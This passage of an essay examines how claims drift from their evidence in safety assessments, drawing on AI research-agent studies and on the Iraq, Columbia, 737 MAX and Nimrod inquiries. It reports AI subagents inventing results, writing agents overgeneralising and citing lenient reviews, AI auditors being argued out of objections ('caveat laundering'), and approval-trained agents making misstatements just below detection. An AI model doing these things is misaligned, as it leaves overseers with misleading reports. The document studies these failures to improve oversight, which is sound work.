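Agents have done much worse without a benchmark to aim at. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished research papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded Claude's versions as they would conference submissions, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

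The agents had done all the engineering without help, but they drew broad conclusions from small tests. One was supposed to design a way to detect when the data given to a model no longer resembles the data it was built for. After its early attempts failed, it argued that no such detector could exist. One of the human experts called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Turning "we found no evidence" into a negative finding is the same error, but here it occurred at the start of the chain.

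A reviewing agent had noticed the problem, raised many of the criticisms that the experts later made, and never recommended acceptance. But it listed serious faults among minor ones, and the writing agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of designing a better experiment. An outside AI tool was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts. Both writing agents cited this recommendation in their final reports, so an overseer who read only those reports could easily have given too much weight to the least critical reviewer.

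The agents were more honest than one might expect from the figures on impossible coding tasks. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent results, and the agents dropped attractive claims when tests failed. The study covers only two papers, though, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Some members of the core team are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. The team repeated one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw many of the same failures. It plans further tests with newer models.

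### The case for optimism

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes research by how people can check it. Some work only has to improve a number. In experimental science, people disagree about what a result means, but more experiments can usually settle it. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, they can only think and argue. Carlsmith believes that much alignment research resembles experimental science, which humans have a good record of evaluating. Agents could do a huge amount of this experimental work, partly to find better ways of checking the conceptual work.

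He also points out that people can evaluate the process that produced a work as well as the work itself. Someone who can't follow a textbook on string theory can still ask who wrote and reviewed it. With AI agents, researchers can study whether good performance on easy tasks carries over to harder ones that humans can still check, and use the results to estimate how the agents will do on tasks humans can't check.

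Bowkis and colleagues would probably agree that experimental work is the right place to start. But Carlsmith himself says that a safety case is at least partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. Small judgements made while running tests can also introduce errors long before the evidence is combined. Both papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues were experimental, and the experts objected mainly to the choice of data and the conclusions.

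Leike argues that developers don't have to make a superintelligence safe by themselves. They need a model they can trust that is as good at alignment research as they are. They could understand its work because it would be in their own field. In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that evaluating such research is easier than doing it. The AI reviewer that found faults the writing agents could not repair fits this view. But it turned down every draft, so nobody knows whether it would have recognised a good one.

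Leike also suggests having models replicate the most interesting results many times. This would expose flukes, but copies of the same model might repeat a shared mistake each time. A reader of *Alignment is not solved* similarly objected that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, and that research by one model, or by a few closely related ones, would lack that protection. Leike also admits that his team spent a good part of 2025 on hard tasks without clear criteria and made little progress. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) does not consider current alignment good enough for automated researchers to take over the work.

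Some commenters on a summary of the Bowkis paper thought it exaggerated the risk of overconfidence. One argued that people discount work from sources they trust less, so millions of AI-generated papers would change their minds only as much as thousands of human-written ones. This would waste a lot of effort but not necessarily create a false sense of safety.

Bowkis and colleagues could answer that discounting each paper does not correct for a shared source. In the earlier example of ten favourable reports, a wary overseer might cut each report's likelihood ratio from 3 to 1.5. The ten ratios would still multiply to about 58, although the reports justify a combined ratio of only about 10 because they share an assumption. The overseer would put the probability of danger at 0.4% instead of 2.4%, and each further report would widen the gap.

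Another commenter, who works on checking the safety of physical AI systems, thought more of the problem could be measured than the paper implies. Engineers in that field record which situations their tests have covered and search systematically for ones they have missed. The commenter conceded that these methods do not help to combine evidence from studies that depend on one another.

### When agents check agents

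Jeannot (2026) argues in *The Industrialization of Research* that systematic errors could compound when AI systems run the whole research cycle, but does not test this experimentally. There is little direct evidence on how errors pass between research agents. Kirgis and colleagues examined runs in which a main agent gave some of its work to subagents, and found five cases in which a subagent invented or misrepresented results. The main agent caught all five, and none reached the final draft.

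This is encouraging, but the main agent had instructions to double-check the subagents' work. In Zeng's experiment, the small model had nothing to check a wrong name against, and the error usually reached the end of the chain. Five cases are also too few to establish how reliable such checks are, and they would not include any error that both the main agent and the researchers missed.

An AI auditor may also notice a problem and then let it go. The blog post *Who Audits the Auditors?* reports an experiment with 150 invented cases about purchasing, system access and disclosing a model's weaknesses. In each case, an AI "actor" had some evidence for its decision but not enough to satisfy the policy. An AI auditor gave a first verdict, and in most versions the actor could reply before the auditor gave its final verdict.

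In one case, a model had passed its overall test but performed poorly for some small-business customers. The auditor objected at first. The actor admitted the weakness and proposed to approve the model anyway, with the weakness disclosed and more tests to follow. In similar cases, where the auditor had objected and the actor then offered no new evidence, the auditor changed its verdict to "compliant" or "compliant with caveats" about 12% of the time. When the actor could not reply, the auditor made no such change in 25 cases. The difference is probably real, because if the true rate were 12%, the chance of seeing no changes in 25 cases would be only about 4%.

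Some of these changes may have been reasonable. The policy in the small-business example allowed weaknesses that the developer had disclosed, so an offer to disclose one was at least relevant. But the auditor had no new facts about how serious the weakness was. The author calls the general pattern "caveat laundering", because missing evidence becomes a caveat, which then serves as permission.

When the author reminded auditors to stay independent and not to accept confidence or polish as evidence, the rate of unjustified changes fell from 12% to 4%. The remaining failures all concerned disclosing a model's weaknesses, the subject closest to a system card. They occurred especially when the actor could read the auditor's full reasoning and so knew exactly which objection to address. Hiding that reasoning would make the auditor harder to persuade, but also harder to correct when the auditor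 was wrong.

The author suggests that an objection in such exchanges should stand until the audited party supplies evidence that meets it, or the auditor withdraws the requirement and explains why. The author admits that a strict version of this rule would be hard to apply, because a new analysis of old facts can be a good reason to change one's mind. Even so, a written explanation would let the overseer see that the auditor had once objected.

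### Proposed remedies

Bowkis and colleagues ultimately want agents that do the difficult tasks well. One approach is to train them on similar tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over, but nobody can confirm that it has without some way to check the difficult tasks. Another is scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people evaluate work, for example by dividing a large question into smaller ones or by debating each other in front of a human judge. These methods suit questions whose answers follow logically from the parts. The parts of a safety assessment are probabilities that depend on one another, and existing methods have no satisfactory way to combine them.

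To handle the volume of research, they propose "compactification". From time to time, an agent would carry out a few new studies designed to capture what a large body of research had found. A separate agent would then read only the new studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original research. The new studies would score higher the more accurate these predictions were. People would have far fewer papers to check, and fewer connections between them to consider. However, the score rewards agreement with the original research. If hundreds of studies share a false assumption, a condensed set that reproduces their conclusions will still score well. Reviewers would have to find the assumption themselves, although they might have time to look for it with only a few papers to read.

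Chen and colleagues already use a simpler safeguard. Before seeing any results, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method, and it could not change the paper afterwards. A monitor compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if the two differed materially or the paper left out an essential detail. This catches a misstatement at the link where it arises, but only if the monitor recognises it.

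Exercises with planted errors can test reviewers. Bowkis and colleagues propose having one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team tries to find them with AI help. Carlsmith suggests a similar exercise for conceptual work, using subtly bad philosophical arguments and readers who can't detect the flaws unaided.

Such an exercise can also give a rough estimate of how many real errors remain. Suppose reviewers find 16 of 20 planted errors, or 80%, along with 40 real ones. If the real errors are as easy to find as the planted ones, there were about 50 and 10 are left. If they are only half as easy to find, there were about 100 and 60 are left. The second case may be closer to the truth, because people can only plant the kinds of error that they or their agents think of, while training tends to leave AI authors making the kinds that reviewers miss.

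Developers can also use reviewers from a different model family, one that another company built and trained separately. These reviewers don't share the original model's weights, but they may still share some of its training data and many of its assumptions. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, which come from different companies, both ran tests that were too small when they worked on the same research question. Developers could measure how much a second family adds by planting errors. Two families that each miss 20% of the errors would together miss 4% if their mistakes were independent, but 20% if they always missed the same ones.

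## Incentives and fault when many parties contribute

Reviewers can also miss the same errors because they all have something to lose by pointing them out. An engineer who reports a failed test may delay a release, the manager who passes the report on will have to explain it, and an outside expert who objects too often may not get the next contract. They can all choose wording that plays down problems without lying or even speaking to one another. If this leads to a disaster, someone has to work out who was at fault, and official inquiries have done this in very different ways.

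### Why bad news shrinks on its way up

In 1970, the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named the reluctance to pass on bad news the MUM effect, from "keeping mum about undesirable messages". In one experiment, participants took a message for another student, who had to phone home about some very good or very bad news. They readily told the student that the news was good. If it was bad, they more often passed on only the request to phone home, which was true but left out that the news was bad.

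Those participants had little to fear from the student. Employees may have more to fear from a boss, and this seems to affect what they report. In William Read's 1962 study of managers in three American companies, those who most wanted promotion gave their superiors the least accurate picture of their problems, especially if they didn't trust those superiors.

Two economists applied the same idea to whole organisations. Gordon Tullock, in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965), argued that officials who want to rise have good reason to tell their superiors what pleases them. They can do this because each level has to condense what it receives and can choose what to drop. Anthony Downs, in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), calculated that if officials at each step pass on half of what they receive, the head of a seven-level organisation gets 1/64 of the original information. He expected officials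 to keep the parts that made them look good.

Oliver Williamson (1967) turned this loss into a formula, to explain why firms don't grow forever. Suppose each manager directs s people, the firm has n levels, and a fraction α of what the top intends survives each step. The useful output of the people at the bottom is then

Q = θ(αs)ⁿ⁻¹

where θ is what one of them would produce with perfect instructions. With seven levels, five people under each manager and α at 0.9, the firm has 15,625 people at the bottom but gets the output of about 8,300. Williamson had both directions in mind, since reports lose accuracy going up and instructions lose it coming down. But he assumed that α is the same at every step, and his formula covers only how much is lost. For the direction of the loss, one has to go back to Tullock and Downs.

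Downs also noticed that experienced superiors correct for their subordinates' bias. This works if they know how large the bias is. In the earlier example, six writers each lowered the odds by 15% and turned a 30% probability into 14%. An overseer who knew this could reverse it exactly. But if the writers had honestly reported 30%, the same correction would raise it to 53%. Worse, writers who expect their readers to discount everything may start to exaggerate to be understood.

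### Paid reviewers and selective checking

An outside reviewer may still depend on the hierarchy for money or access. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested the effect of payment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) reports that auditors under this system found 7% of plants above the legal limit for particles in the air, while independent measurements put the share at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit.

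For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. Later they also paid the auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely than those at the other factories to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. The trial shows that similar professionals measuring similar chimneys reported very different results under different terms, but the researchers changed several terms together, so it can't show how much of the difference was due to the source of the money.

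AI evaluators often depend on the developer for access to an unreleased model, and they can't easily buy a substitute. They may also need the developer's permission to publish, as METR did for its review of Anthropic's report. An evaluator who wants to test the next model has a reason to write "limited" rather than "inadequate", even if nobody at the developer has hinted that they should.

A subtler bias arises when people check only the answers they don't like. In a 1992 study, Peter Ditto and David Lopez gave students a saliva test for an invented enzyme deficiency. Students who believed an unchanged test strip meant bad news watched it longer before accepting the result, and were more likely to repeat the test, than students who believed it meant good news.

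Checking only one kind of result can make a record's total less accurate even if every correction is right. Suppose a team runs 20 safety tests, of which the model truly passes 10, and records one result in five wrongly. The log will typically show 10 passes and 10 failures, with 2 wrong entries in each group. If the team then rechecks only the failures and corrects the 2 mistakes, the log will show 12 passes and 8 failures. It will have fewer wrong entries, but the total number of passes, which was right before, will be wrong. Anthropic's follow-up interviews carried this risk because they covered only the five staff members who had given the higher answers.

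### Iraq: one truck and 500 tons

In October 2002, the US intelligence agencies stated in a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint assessment, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Senate Intelligence Committee staff later spent a year comparing the estimate with the intelligence reports it was based on. The committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) concludes that most of the estimate's major judgements were overstated or unsupported.

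One of the committee's examples of "layering", the building of new assessments on old ones, concerns chemical weapons.

| Judgement | Main support |
|---|---|
| The presence of a certain tanker truck may indicate chemical or biological weapons activity. | The truck |
| Iraq may have been moving chemical weapons in spring 2002. | The judgement about the truck |
| Iraq has resumed making chemical agents and may hold as much as 500 metric tons, much of it added in the past year. | The judgement about the movements |

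The committee accepted layering as a legitimate and often useful method, so long as analysts carry the uncertainties forward. If each of these three inferences had been 70% likely to be sound, the chance that all three were sound would have been only 34%. (The committee gave no such figures.) If the truck was unrelated to the weapons, Iraq might still have had them, but the truck would not have been evidence that it did.

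*Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) points out that the estimate did contain caveats. The analysts even admitted that they had little specific information about the stockpile. But a reader who sees "probably" or "possibly" still can't tell that the judgement depends largely on a truck. Those words describe the writer's confidence, but not what would have to be wrong for the claim to be false.

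The analysts understandably leaned towards alarm, since the agencies had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991 and had just failed to detect the attacks of 11 September. Some of the caveats had the same slant. The agencies warned that they were probably seeing "only a portion" of Iraq's efforts, but didn't explain that there might be little more to see. Analysts also checked selectively, assuming that sources who denied the weapons existed were lying or ignorant, and treating those who reported weapons as valuable. When UN inspectors returned in late 2002 and found no sign of biological weapons work at a suspected site, analysts blamed the inspectors' inexperience.

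There was little outside review to correct this. The agencies circulated a first draft on 23 September and approved the final text on 1 October. They skipped the usual peer review, and a senior official told the committee that the four officers who shared the work had amounted to a "virtual peer review". Separately, contractors studied Iraq's aluminium tubes for the CIA in one day, using only information from the CIA. The committee saw this as rationalising a shared belief.

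The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Patterns* (2004) reports that government officials then dropped the estimate's caveats and probabilities from their public statements. The senators found no evidence that political pressure had caused the exaggeration. However, the Acronym Institute's *Senate Intelligence Committee Report on Pre-War Intelligence on Iraq* (2004) includes a statement by vice-chairman John Rockefeller that members disagreed about whether the government had applied such pressure.

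The committee was also involved in the events it investigated. Several of its members had asked for the estimate that September, and the agencies wrote it in about three weeks. The Heritage Foundation criticised the senators for not examining why they themselves hadn't looked more closely at the evidence.

### Columbia: a doubt at the bottom of a slide

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the shuttle's left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, a team of engineers from NASA and its contractors had to judge whether it could land safely. They used a computer model based on tests with much smaller pieces of debris.

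The team summarised this evidence in slides. One had a reassuring heading, to the effect that test data indicated "conservatism" in the model. Near the bottom, in small type, the team noted that the flight condition was "significantly outside" the test database. The foam had a volume of about 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times the 3 cubic inches used in the tests. *NYT Magazine* (2003) described the slide as so full of nested bullet points and odd abbreviations that it was "nearly impossible to untangle".

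The engineers presented their slides to a mid-level manager, who then gave the senior mission managers a short spoken summary. The summary included the conclusion that there was no danger to the flight but left out the gap between 3 and 1,920. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found it "easy to understand" how a senior manager could read the slide without realising that lives were at stake.

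A better slide might not have been enough. The slide was about the heat-resistant tiles, but the foam had broken a panel on the front edge of the wing. The engineers had also tried several routes to get photographs of the wing, but managers didn't pursue the requests. According to the board, the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when NASA would normally have required proof that it was safe. This made doubts much harder to pass up the hierarchy than reassurances. The managers had also seen foam strike earlier shuttles that landed safely.

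NASA had safety staff whose job was to object. In chapter 7 of its report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board says their silence "undermined oversight". Senior managers could easily have taken that silence for agreement, although it was not evidence about the wing's condition.

### The 737 MAX: a change that did not reach everyone

Boeing added a system called MCAS to the 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down without pilot input. In the original design, it worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and could move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The system could now act on a false reading from a single sensor. It did so in two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

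The US transport department's inspector general published a timeline of the certification in 2020, which shows that knowledge of the change was unevenly spread.

| Party | What it knew or did |
|---|---|
| Boeing's engineers | Made MCAS stronger and judged that this did not create a greater hazard |
| Boeing, as applicant | Did not send the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certification documents detailing the change |
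| FAA flight-test staff | Knew about the change |
| Key FAA certification engineers | Told the inspector general that they did not know |
| FAA staff who decided on pilot training | Told the inspector general that they did not know |

It would therefore be inaccurate to say either that the FAA knew or that it did not. A true statement can also become false later. The description of MCAS as weak was once correct, but it misled people who still relied on it after the design changed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel, reported in 2019 that the certification documents had not kept up with the design and contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete system.

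Boeing maintained that the FAA had considered the final version of the system, including in test flights. But the company had assumed that pilots would recognise a fault and respond within seconds. According to a 2020 report by the transport committee of the House of Representatives, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic. The assumption about response times mattered more once the system was stronger, so people should have re-examined it then.

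### Nimrod: three parties and an unread report

RAF Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed and touched a hot pipe. The Ministry of Defence had recently paid for a safety case to find such hazards. It cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

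The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, follows the safety case through three organisations. BAE Systems carried out the first two phases but left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", often with only a vague recommendation for further work. The fire hazard from the hot pipe was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that the job was complete and deliberately did not disclose how much was unfinished.

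The ministry's Nimrod project team accepted the work without reading the reports carefully. It then dealt with the remaining hazards itself and rated the fire risk "Tolerable". QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. It sent a poorly briefed person to a critical meeting and signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

The safety case nominally had the support of the manufacturer, the customer and an independent expert. But the customer's project team and QinetiQ, the independent expert, had hardly examined the work they endorsed, and each could be reassured by the other's approval. Most of those involved also believed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. All three organisations drew on that belief, and it was wrong about the fire hazard.

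The ministry's staff had incentives to finish quickly. *The Nimrod Review* describes a shift towards financial targets, including a 20% cut in costs over five years. A former senior officer quoted by Aerossurance recalled that by 2004 people who wanted to get ahead had to be on top of their budgets, rather than airworthiness as before.

### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials: The Problem of Many Hands* (1980). Because many officials contribute to a government's decisions in many ways, it is hard even in principle to identify who is morally responsible for the outcome. Thompson rejected the common answer that the person at the top is responsible for everything, because that person may have had no part in the mistake. He also rejected the common answer that the whole group is responsible, because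 then no particular person may have to answer for anything.

Thompson preferred to ask whether each person's act or omission helped cause the result, and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance is an excuse only if the person wasn't negligent in remaining ignorant. He was also sceptical of the excuse that somebody else would have done the same thing.

Identifying who caused a decision is harder than it looks. In the six-link example, the final estimate was 14%, below the 20% at which the developer had to add safeguards. If any one of the writers had been perfectly accurate, the final estimate would have been 16%, and the developer would still have added no safeguards. Each writer can truthfully say that getting it right would have made no difference, so by this test nobody caused the decision.

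The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a better test in 1985, under which an act contributed to a result if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce it. Three shadings leave the estimate at 21%, and a fourth takes it to 18%. Any four of the six are therefore enough to reverse the decision, and each of those four is necessary to its set. By Wright's test, all six writers contributed to the outcome. Derek Parfit argued similarly in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be morally wrong because of what it does together with other people's acts, even if its own effect is too small to notice.

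A person can contribute to an outcome without being at fault for it. A writer who faithfully summarised a misleading draft, had no access to the test records and had no duty to ask for them may have done nothing wrong. Most people in a chain could be in that position. But for nobody to be at fault, every misstatement would have to be one its writer could not reasonably have noticed, and the organisation would need a good reason for not assigning someone to compare the end of the chain with the beginning.

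None of the four cases meets that standard. QinetiQ could have read the reports, and the Iraq estimate could have mentioned the truck. Boeing knew that MCAS had changed. NASA's engineers had written down the most important limitation, and someone senior only needed to ask how large the test pieces had been.

Investigators know what went wrong, which makes warnings look clearer than they were. The Senate committee's staff tried to ignore postwar findings from Iraq until they had finished analysing the earlier material. The committee also warned that careful analysis can be completely wrong and careless analysis completely right. Fault therefore depends on whether a statement matched its inputs. But inquiries study failures, so nobody knows how many equally careless chains ended in a correct answer.

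### Naming people or blaming systems

Haddon-Cave criticised ten individuals as well as their organisations. Three worked for BAE, three for the project team and two for QinetiQ. The other two were senior officers who had run the ministry's logistics organisation during the cuts. According to SKYbrary's *Nimrod Review*, his stated test was to criticise people only where he thought it "necessary, fair, proportionate and in the public interest", judging them by what one could reasonably expect of someone with their rank and role at the time.

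The inquiry sat on the ministry's premises with some of the ministry's staff, which might have raised doubts about its independence. Pennington, in *Normalisation of Deviance*, thought that the inquiry's conclusions and its naming of incompetent individuals removed those doubts. The inquiry also held organisations responsible. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures.

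The Columbia board took the opposite approach. It looked mainly for causes in NASA's history, budget and culture, and warned that investigators too often blame only the last step in a complex process. It also promised witnesses confidentiality so that they would speak openly. The Senate committee took a middle approach. It held managers up the whole chain of command jointly responsible for not challenging their analysts, but this left each manager with little individual responsibility.

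People who expect punishment have another reason to hide bad news, and a replacement who faces the same incentives may well repeat the mistake. But if investigators blame only the culture, people who sign reports they haven't read learn that nothing will happen to them. Haddon-Cave thought investigators could fault both individuals and the culture. He also recommended a "Just Culture", which in safety work usually means that people can report honest mistakes without fear but still answer for recklessness. That distinction seems right for a chain of claims too. It would protect the engineer who recorded six crashed tests, but not a reviewer who endorsed a section without opening it.

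### Who should answer for the top claim

Blaming the last signatory is the easiest rule to apply, because their name is on the document. It gives them a strong reason to ask questions before signing, but it gives everyone earlier in the chain somewhat less reason to be careful. The last signatory is also the furthest from the evidence. If they can't reopen the earlier work, they can only demand more endorsements, which protects them without necessarily improving the claim.

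Prosecutors can also charge someone in the middle of the chain. US prosecutors charged only one individual over the 737 MAX, Boeing's former chief technical pilot, who had dealt with the FAA staff responsible for pilot training. A jury acquitted him in 2022. Neither a conviction nor an acquittal would have explained why news of the change had reached one part of the FAA and not another.

The alternative of giving each party a duty to check spreads the work to people who are closer to the evidence, but it doesn't ensure that they check properly. The project team and QinetiQ both had such duties, and neither carried them out properly. Adding more checkers can even make things worse, as the sociologist Andreas Diekmann's "volunteer's dilemma" (1985) shows.

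Suppose that N reviewers would all suffer a loss B if an error got through, that checking costs each of them c, and that one check is enough. They can't coordinate. A reviewer is willing to leave the matter to chance only if the cost of checking equals the expected loss from not checking. If each reviewer skips the check with probability q, the chance that all the others skip it is q to the power of N − 1, so

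c = B × qᴺ⁻¹

The chance that nobody checks is then (c/B) to the power of N/(N − 1). The table shows the result when checking costs a tenth of the loss.

| Reviewers | Chance that a given reviewer checks | Chance that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
| 3 | 68% | 3% |
| 5 | 44% | 6% |
| 10 | 23% | 8% |

With ten reviewers, the error is about eight times as likely to get past everyone as with two. Real reviewers have professional pride and can talk to each other, so these figures shouldn't be taken literally, but they are some reason to give each reviewer a different task. A reviewer told "You check the crashed runs, and nobody else will" will find it much harder to leave the work to a colleague than one told "please review this section".

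Alternatively, one party can answer for the whole chain. Haddon-Cave recommended clearly identified "Duty Holders" in the armed forces and an independent aviation safety authority. According to the UK MAA's *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014), the government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, and the new authority began work in April 2010. One of the four rejected recommendations was to rename safety cases "risk cases". The name may matter, because one of his complaints was that authors wrote these documents to give the desired answer, that the aircraft was safe.

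The new arrangements did not end the problems. Aerossurance, an aviation consultancy, notes that the RAF grounded its six Sentry aircraft in 2016 because of electrical faults, and that speakers at a 2017 seminar still complained of poor wiring maintenance. However, the safety system worked as intended in the Sentry case, because a routine inspection found the faults before anyone died.

Making one party answerable works only if that party can open the original records, order new tests and stop the release. Without those powers, that party is no different from the last person to sign. It can also make mistakes or become too close to the developer, so it shouldn't be the only check. The best arrangement is probably for one named person to answer for the top claim and for each contributor to answer for a specific piece of checking. An AI developer could make someone outside the product team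 responsible for comparing the board summary with the test logs, and have each reviewer state which logs they opened.

### Keeping each misstatement small on purpose

These arrangements assume that most people are trying to be accurate, but a party that wants to mislead can exploit the same weaknesses. Suppose a manager knows that reviewers query any change of more than about four percentage points. The manager can then lower an estimate from 30% to 14% over several drafts, in steps of three points or less. If a reviewer objects to one change, the manager apologises, reverses it and keeps the others. Each edit has an innocent explanation, and anyone who alleges deception over a single small edit will look unreasonable.

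People may be more comfortable misleading others with true statements, which psychologists call "paltering", than lying. In *Artful Paltering* (2017), Todd Rogers, Richard Zeckhauser and colleagues found that negotiators considered paltering more acceptable than lying when they did it themselves, but people who discovered they had been misled this way judged it about as harshly as a lie.

The finished text may look the same whether the drift was honest or deliberate. Six changes would all favour the product by chance only once in 64 times, but six honest people who all want the product to succeed would be expected to produce the same pattern. Direction alone is therefore poor evidence of intent. Bunching just short of the point at which someone would object is more suspicious, because an honest writer has no particular reason to stop there. The Gujarat auditors' readings just below the legal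 limit were a sign that something was wrong.

The clearest difference between honest drift and deliberate deception is whether anyone knew how far the claim had moved overall. In honest drift, each person typically sees one or two links and believes that the final claim is about right. Someone who misleads on purpose has to track the movement, and may leave traces such as earlier drafts, private messages or a more accurate version for internal use. BAE knew how many hazards it had left open and let its customer believe the work was complete, so Haddon-Cave criticised it for more than carelessness. Boeing's former chief technical pilot wrote to a colleague in 2016 that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)", after discovering how MCAS now behaved. Boeing accepted in a 2021 settlement that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA, but the jury did not convict the former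 chief technical pilot, because intent can be very hard to prove even with private messages.

A discrepancy that arose through honest drift can also become deliberate later. If a safety team discovers a gap between its test logs and the board summary, it may decide to leave it because each sentence is defensible. But the team now knows the total discrepancy, and its response is better evidence of its honesty than how the gap arose. Accounting rules similarly don't let a company excuse an intentional misstatement merely because it is small.

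Bunching is a less reliable sign of deception when AI agents write the drafts. Training on reviewers' approval tends to leave misstatements just too small for them to notice, which could look like careful deception even if the agent isn't trying to deceive anyone. An agent that did want to mislead could produce the same text, and if it wrote several links in the chain, it could easily keep track of the total misstatement.

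Reviewers can respond to both possibilities without knowing which one they face. They can compare the final claim with the original evidence, so that many small changes count as one large one. They can also pick small changes at random and trace them back to the records, rather than ignoring every change below a fixed size. If they check one in five, a party that makes six small changes has a 74% chance of facing at least one check.

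## Tracing a claim back to its evidence

Before anyone can compare a final claim with the original evidence, they have to find that evidence. This can be surprisingly hard, because a sentence in a board paper may cite a summary that cites another summary, or may cite nothing. One person with access to the documents can do it as follows:

1. Copy out the top claim exactly, with its date and the document it comes from.
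2. List everything the claim cites, and anything else it plainly depends on.
3. For each link, write down the statement its author received and the statement they passed on. Note the scope, number and uncertainty, who the author was, and what they saw.
4. Follow every branch until it reaches raw evidence or a dead end. Raw evidence is a record made as something happened, such as a transcript or a completed form. A dead end may be a lost document, an unrecorded conversation, a refusal of access, or a source that doesn't contain the claim.
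5. Mark each change of wording, and decide whether the statement received supports it.
6. Count how many separate sources remain at the ends of the branches.
7. Recheck a sample of links against the raw records.
8. Write down the strongest claim that the remaining evidence supports.

The last step resembles a proposal in *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), a paper about models that can tell when they are being tested. An auditor would report the original claim, the model version, the kinds of evidence they could access, and the narrower claim that the evidence supports.

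### A worked trace

In this invented example, a developer's board reads that "three separate assessments show that our filter stops almost all dangerous biology requests". The tracer starts from the board paper, which is link 5, and works back.

| Link | Who made it, and what they saw | Statement received | Statement passed on | Scope, number and uncertainty | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A policy officer, who saw the system card, the reviewer's letter and an email | The statements from links 2, 3 and 4 | "Three separate assessments show that our filter stops almost all dangerous biology requests." | All requests; no number; no uncertainty | "Separate" is wrong, and 94% has become "almost all". |
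| 4 | The head of safety, who had phoned a consultant | No record | "Our consultant is comfortable with the filter too." | Scope unclear; no number; no uncertainty | Dead end |
| 3 | An outside reviewer, who read the system card | "The filter blocks 94% of dangerous biology requests." | "The reported figure indicates a strong filter." | All requests; no number; no uncertainty | The number has become "strong". |
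| 2 | The system card's writer, who saw the engineer's summary | "The filter blocked 188 of 200 dangerous biology requests, each sent once in English." | "The filter blocks 94% of dangerous biology requests." | All requests; 94%; no uncertainty | The language and the single attempt have gone. |
| 1 | A test engineer, who saw the full log | A log of 200 requests | "The filter blocked 188 of 200 dangerous biology requests, each sent once in English." | English, one attempt each; 188 of 200; no uncertainty | None |

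The three assessments contain only one piece of evidence that can be checked, a test on 200 requests. The outside reviewer saw only the system card, so the letter adds an opinion about the same requests. The consultant may have had excellent reasons, but nobody can check them. The board should therefore count the three assessments as one source, for the same reason that ten reviewers with shared errors can provide less information than two independent ones.

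Reporting 188 out of 200 as 94% is fine, but dropping "each sent once" is more serious because a determined user can try again. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of getting through, a user who tried ten times would have a 46% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, but without those three words the board cannot know to ask about repeated attempts.

The tracer then picks 20 of the 200 log entries at random and reads the full transcripts. In two that the engineer had marked as blocked, the filter cut off the answer only after the model had given useful instructions. If the rest of the log has the same error rate, the filter blocked about 84% of the requests. A sample of 20 is small, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 93%, and someone should rescore the whole log. Until then, the strongest claim the evidence supports is "in one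 test of 200 dangerous biology requests, each sent once in English, the filter blocked between 63% and 93%".

Errors in single links are common enough to justify such checks. *MyCites* describes a study by Todd and colleagues of 306 citations in ecology. In 7.2% of them, the cited article did not support the claim at all, and another 11.1% were open to other readings. If links in safety documents were unsupported at the same 7.2% rate (an assumption, since the study covered only ecology), a chain of five would contain at least one unsupported link 31% of the time. Such a link matters more when the argument depends on it. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* points out that a misquotation may be essential to a paper or merely a courtesy to earlier authors. A tracer should therefore always check the links on which the top claim depends, and a random sample of the others.

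### One belief in 242 papers

Tracing can also reveal how a whole profession came to believe something. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) examines the belief that in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid and are damaged by it. β amyloid is a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease.

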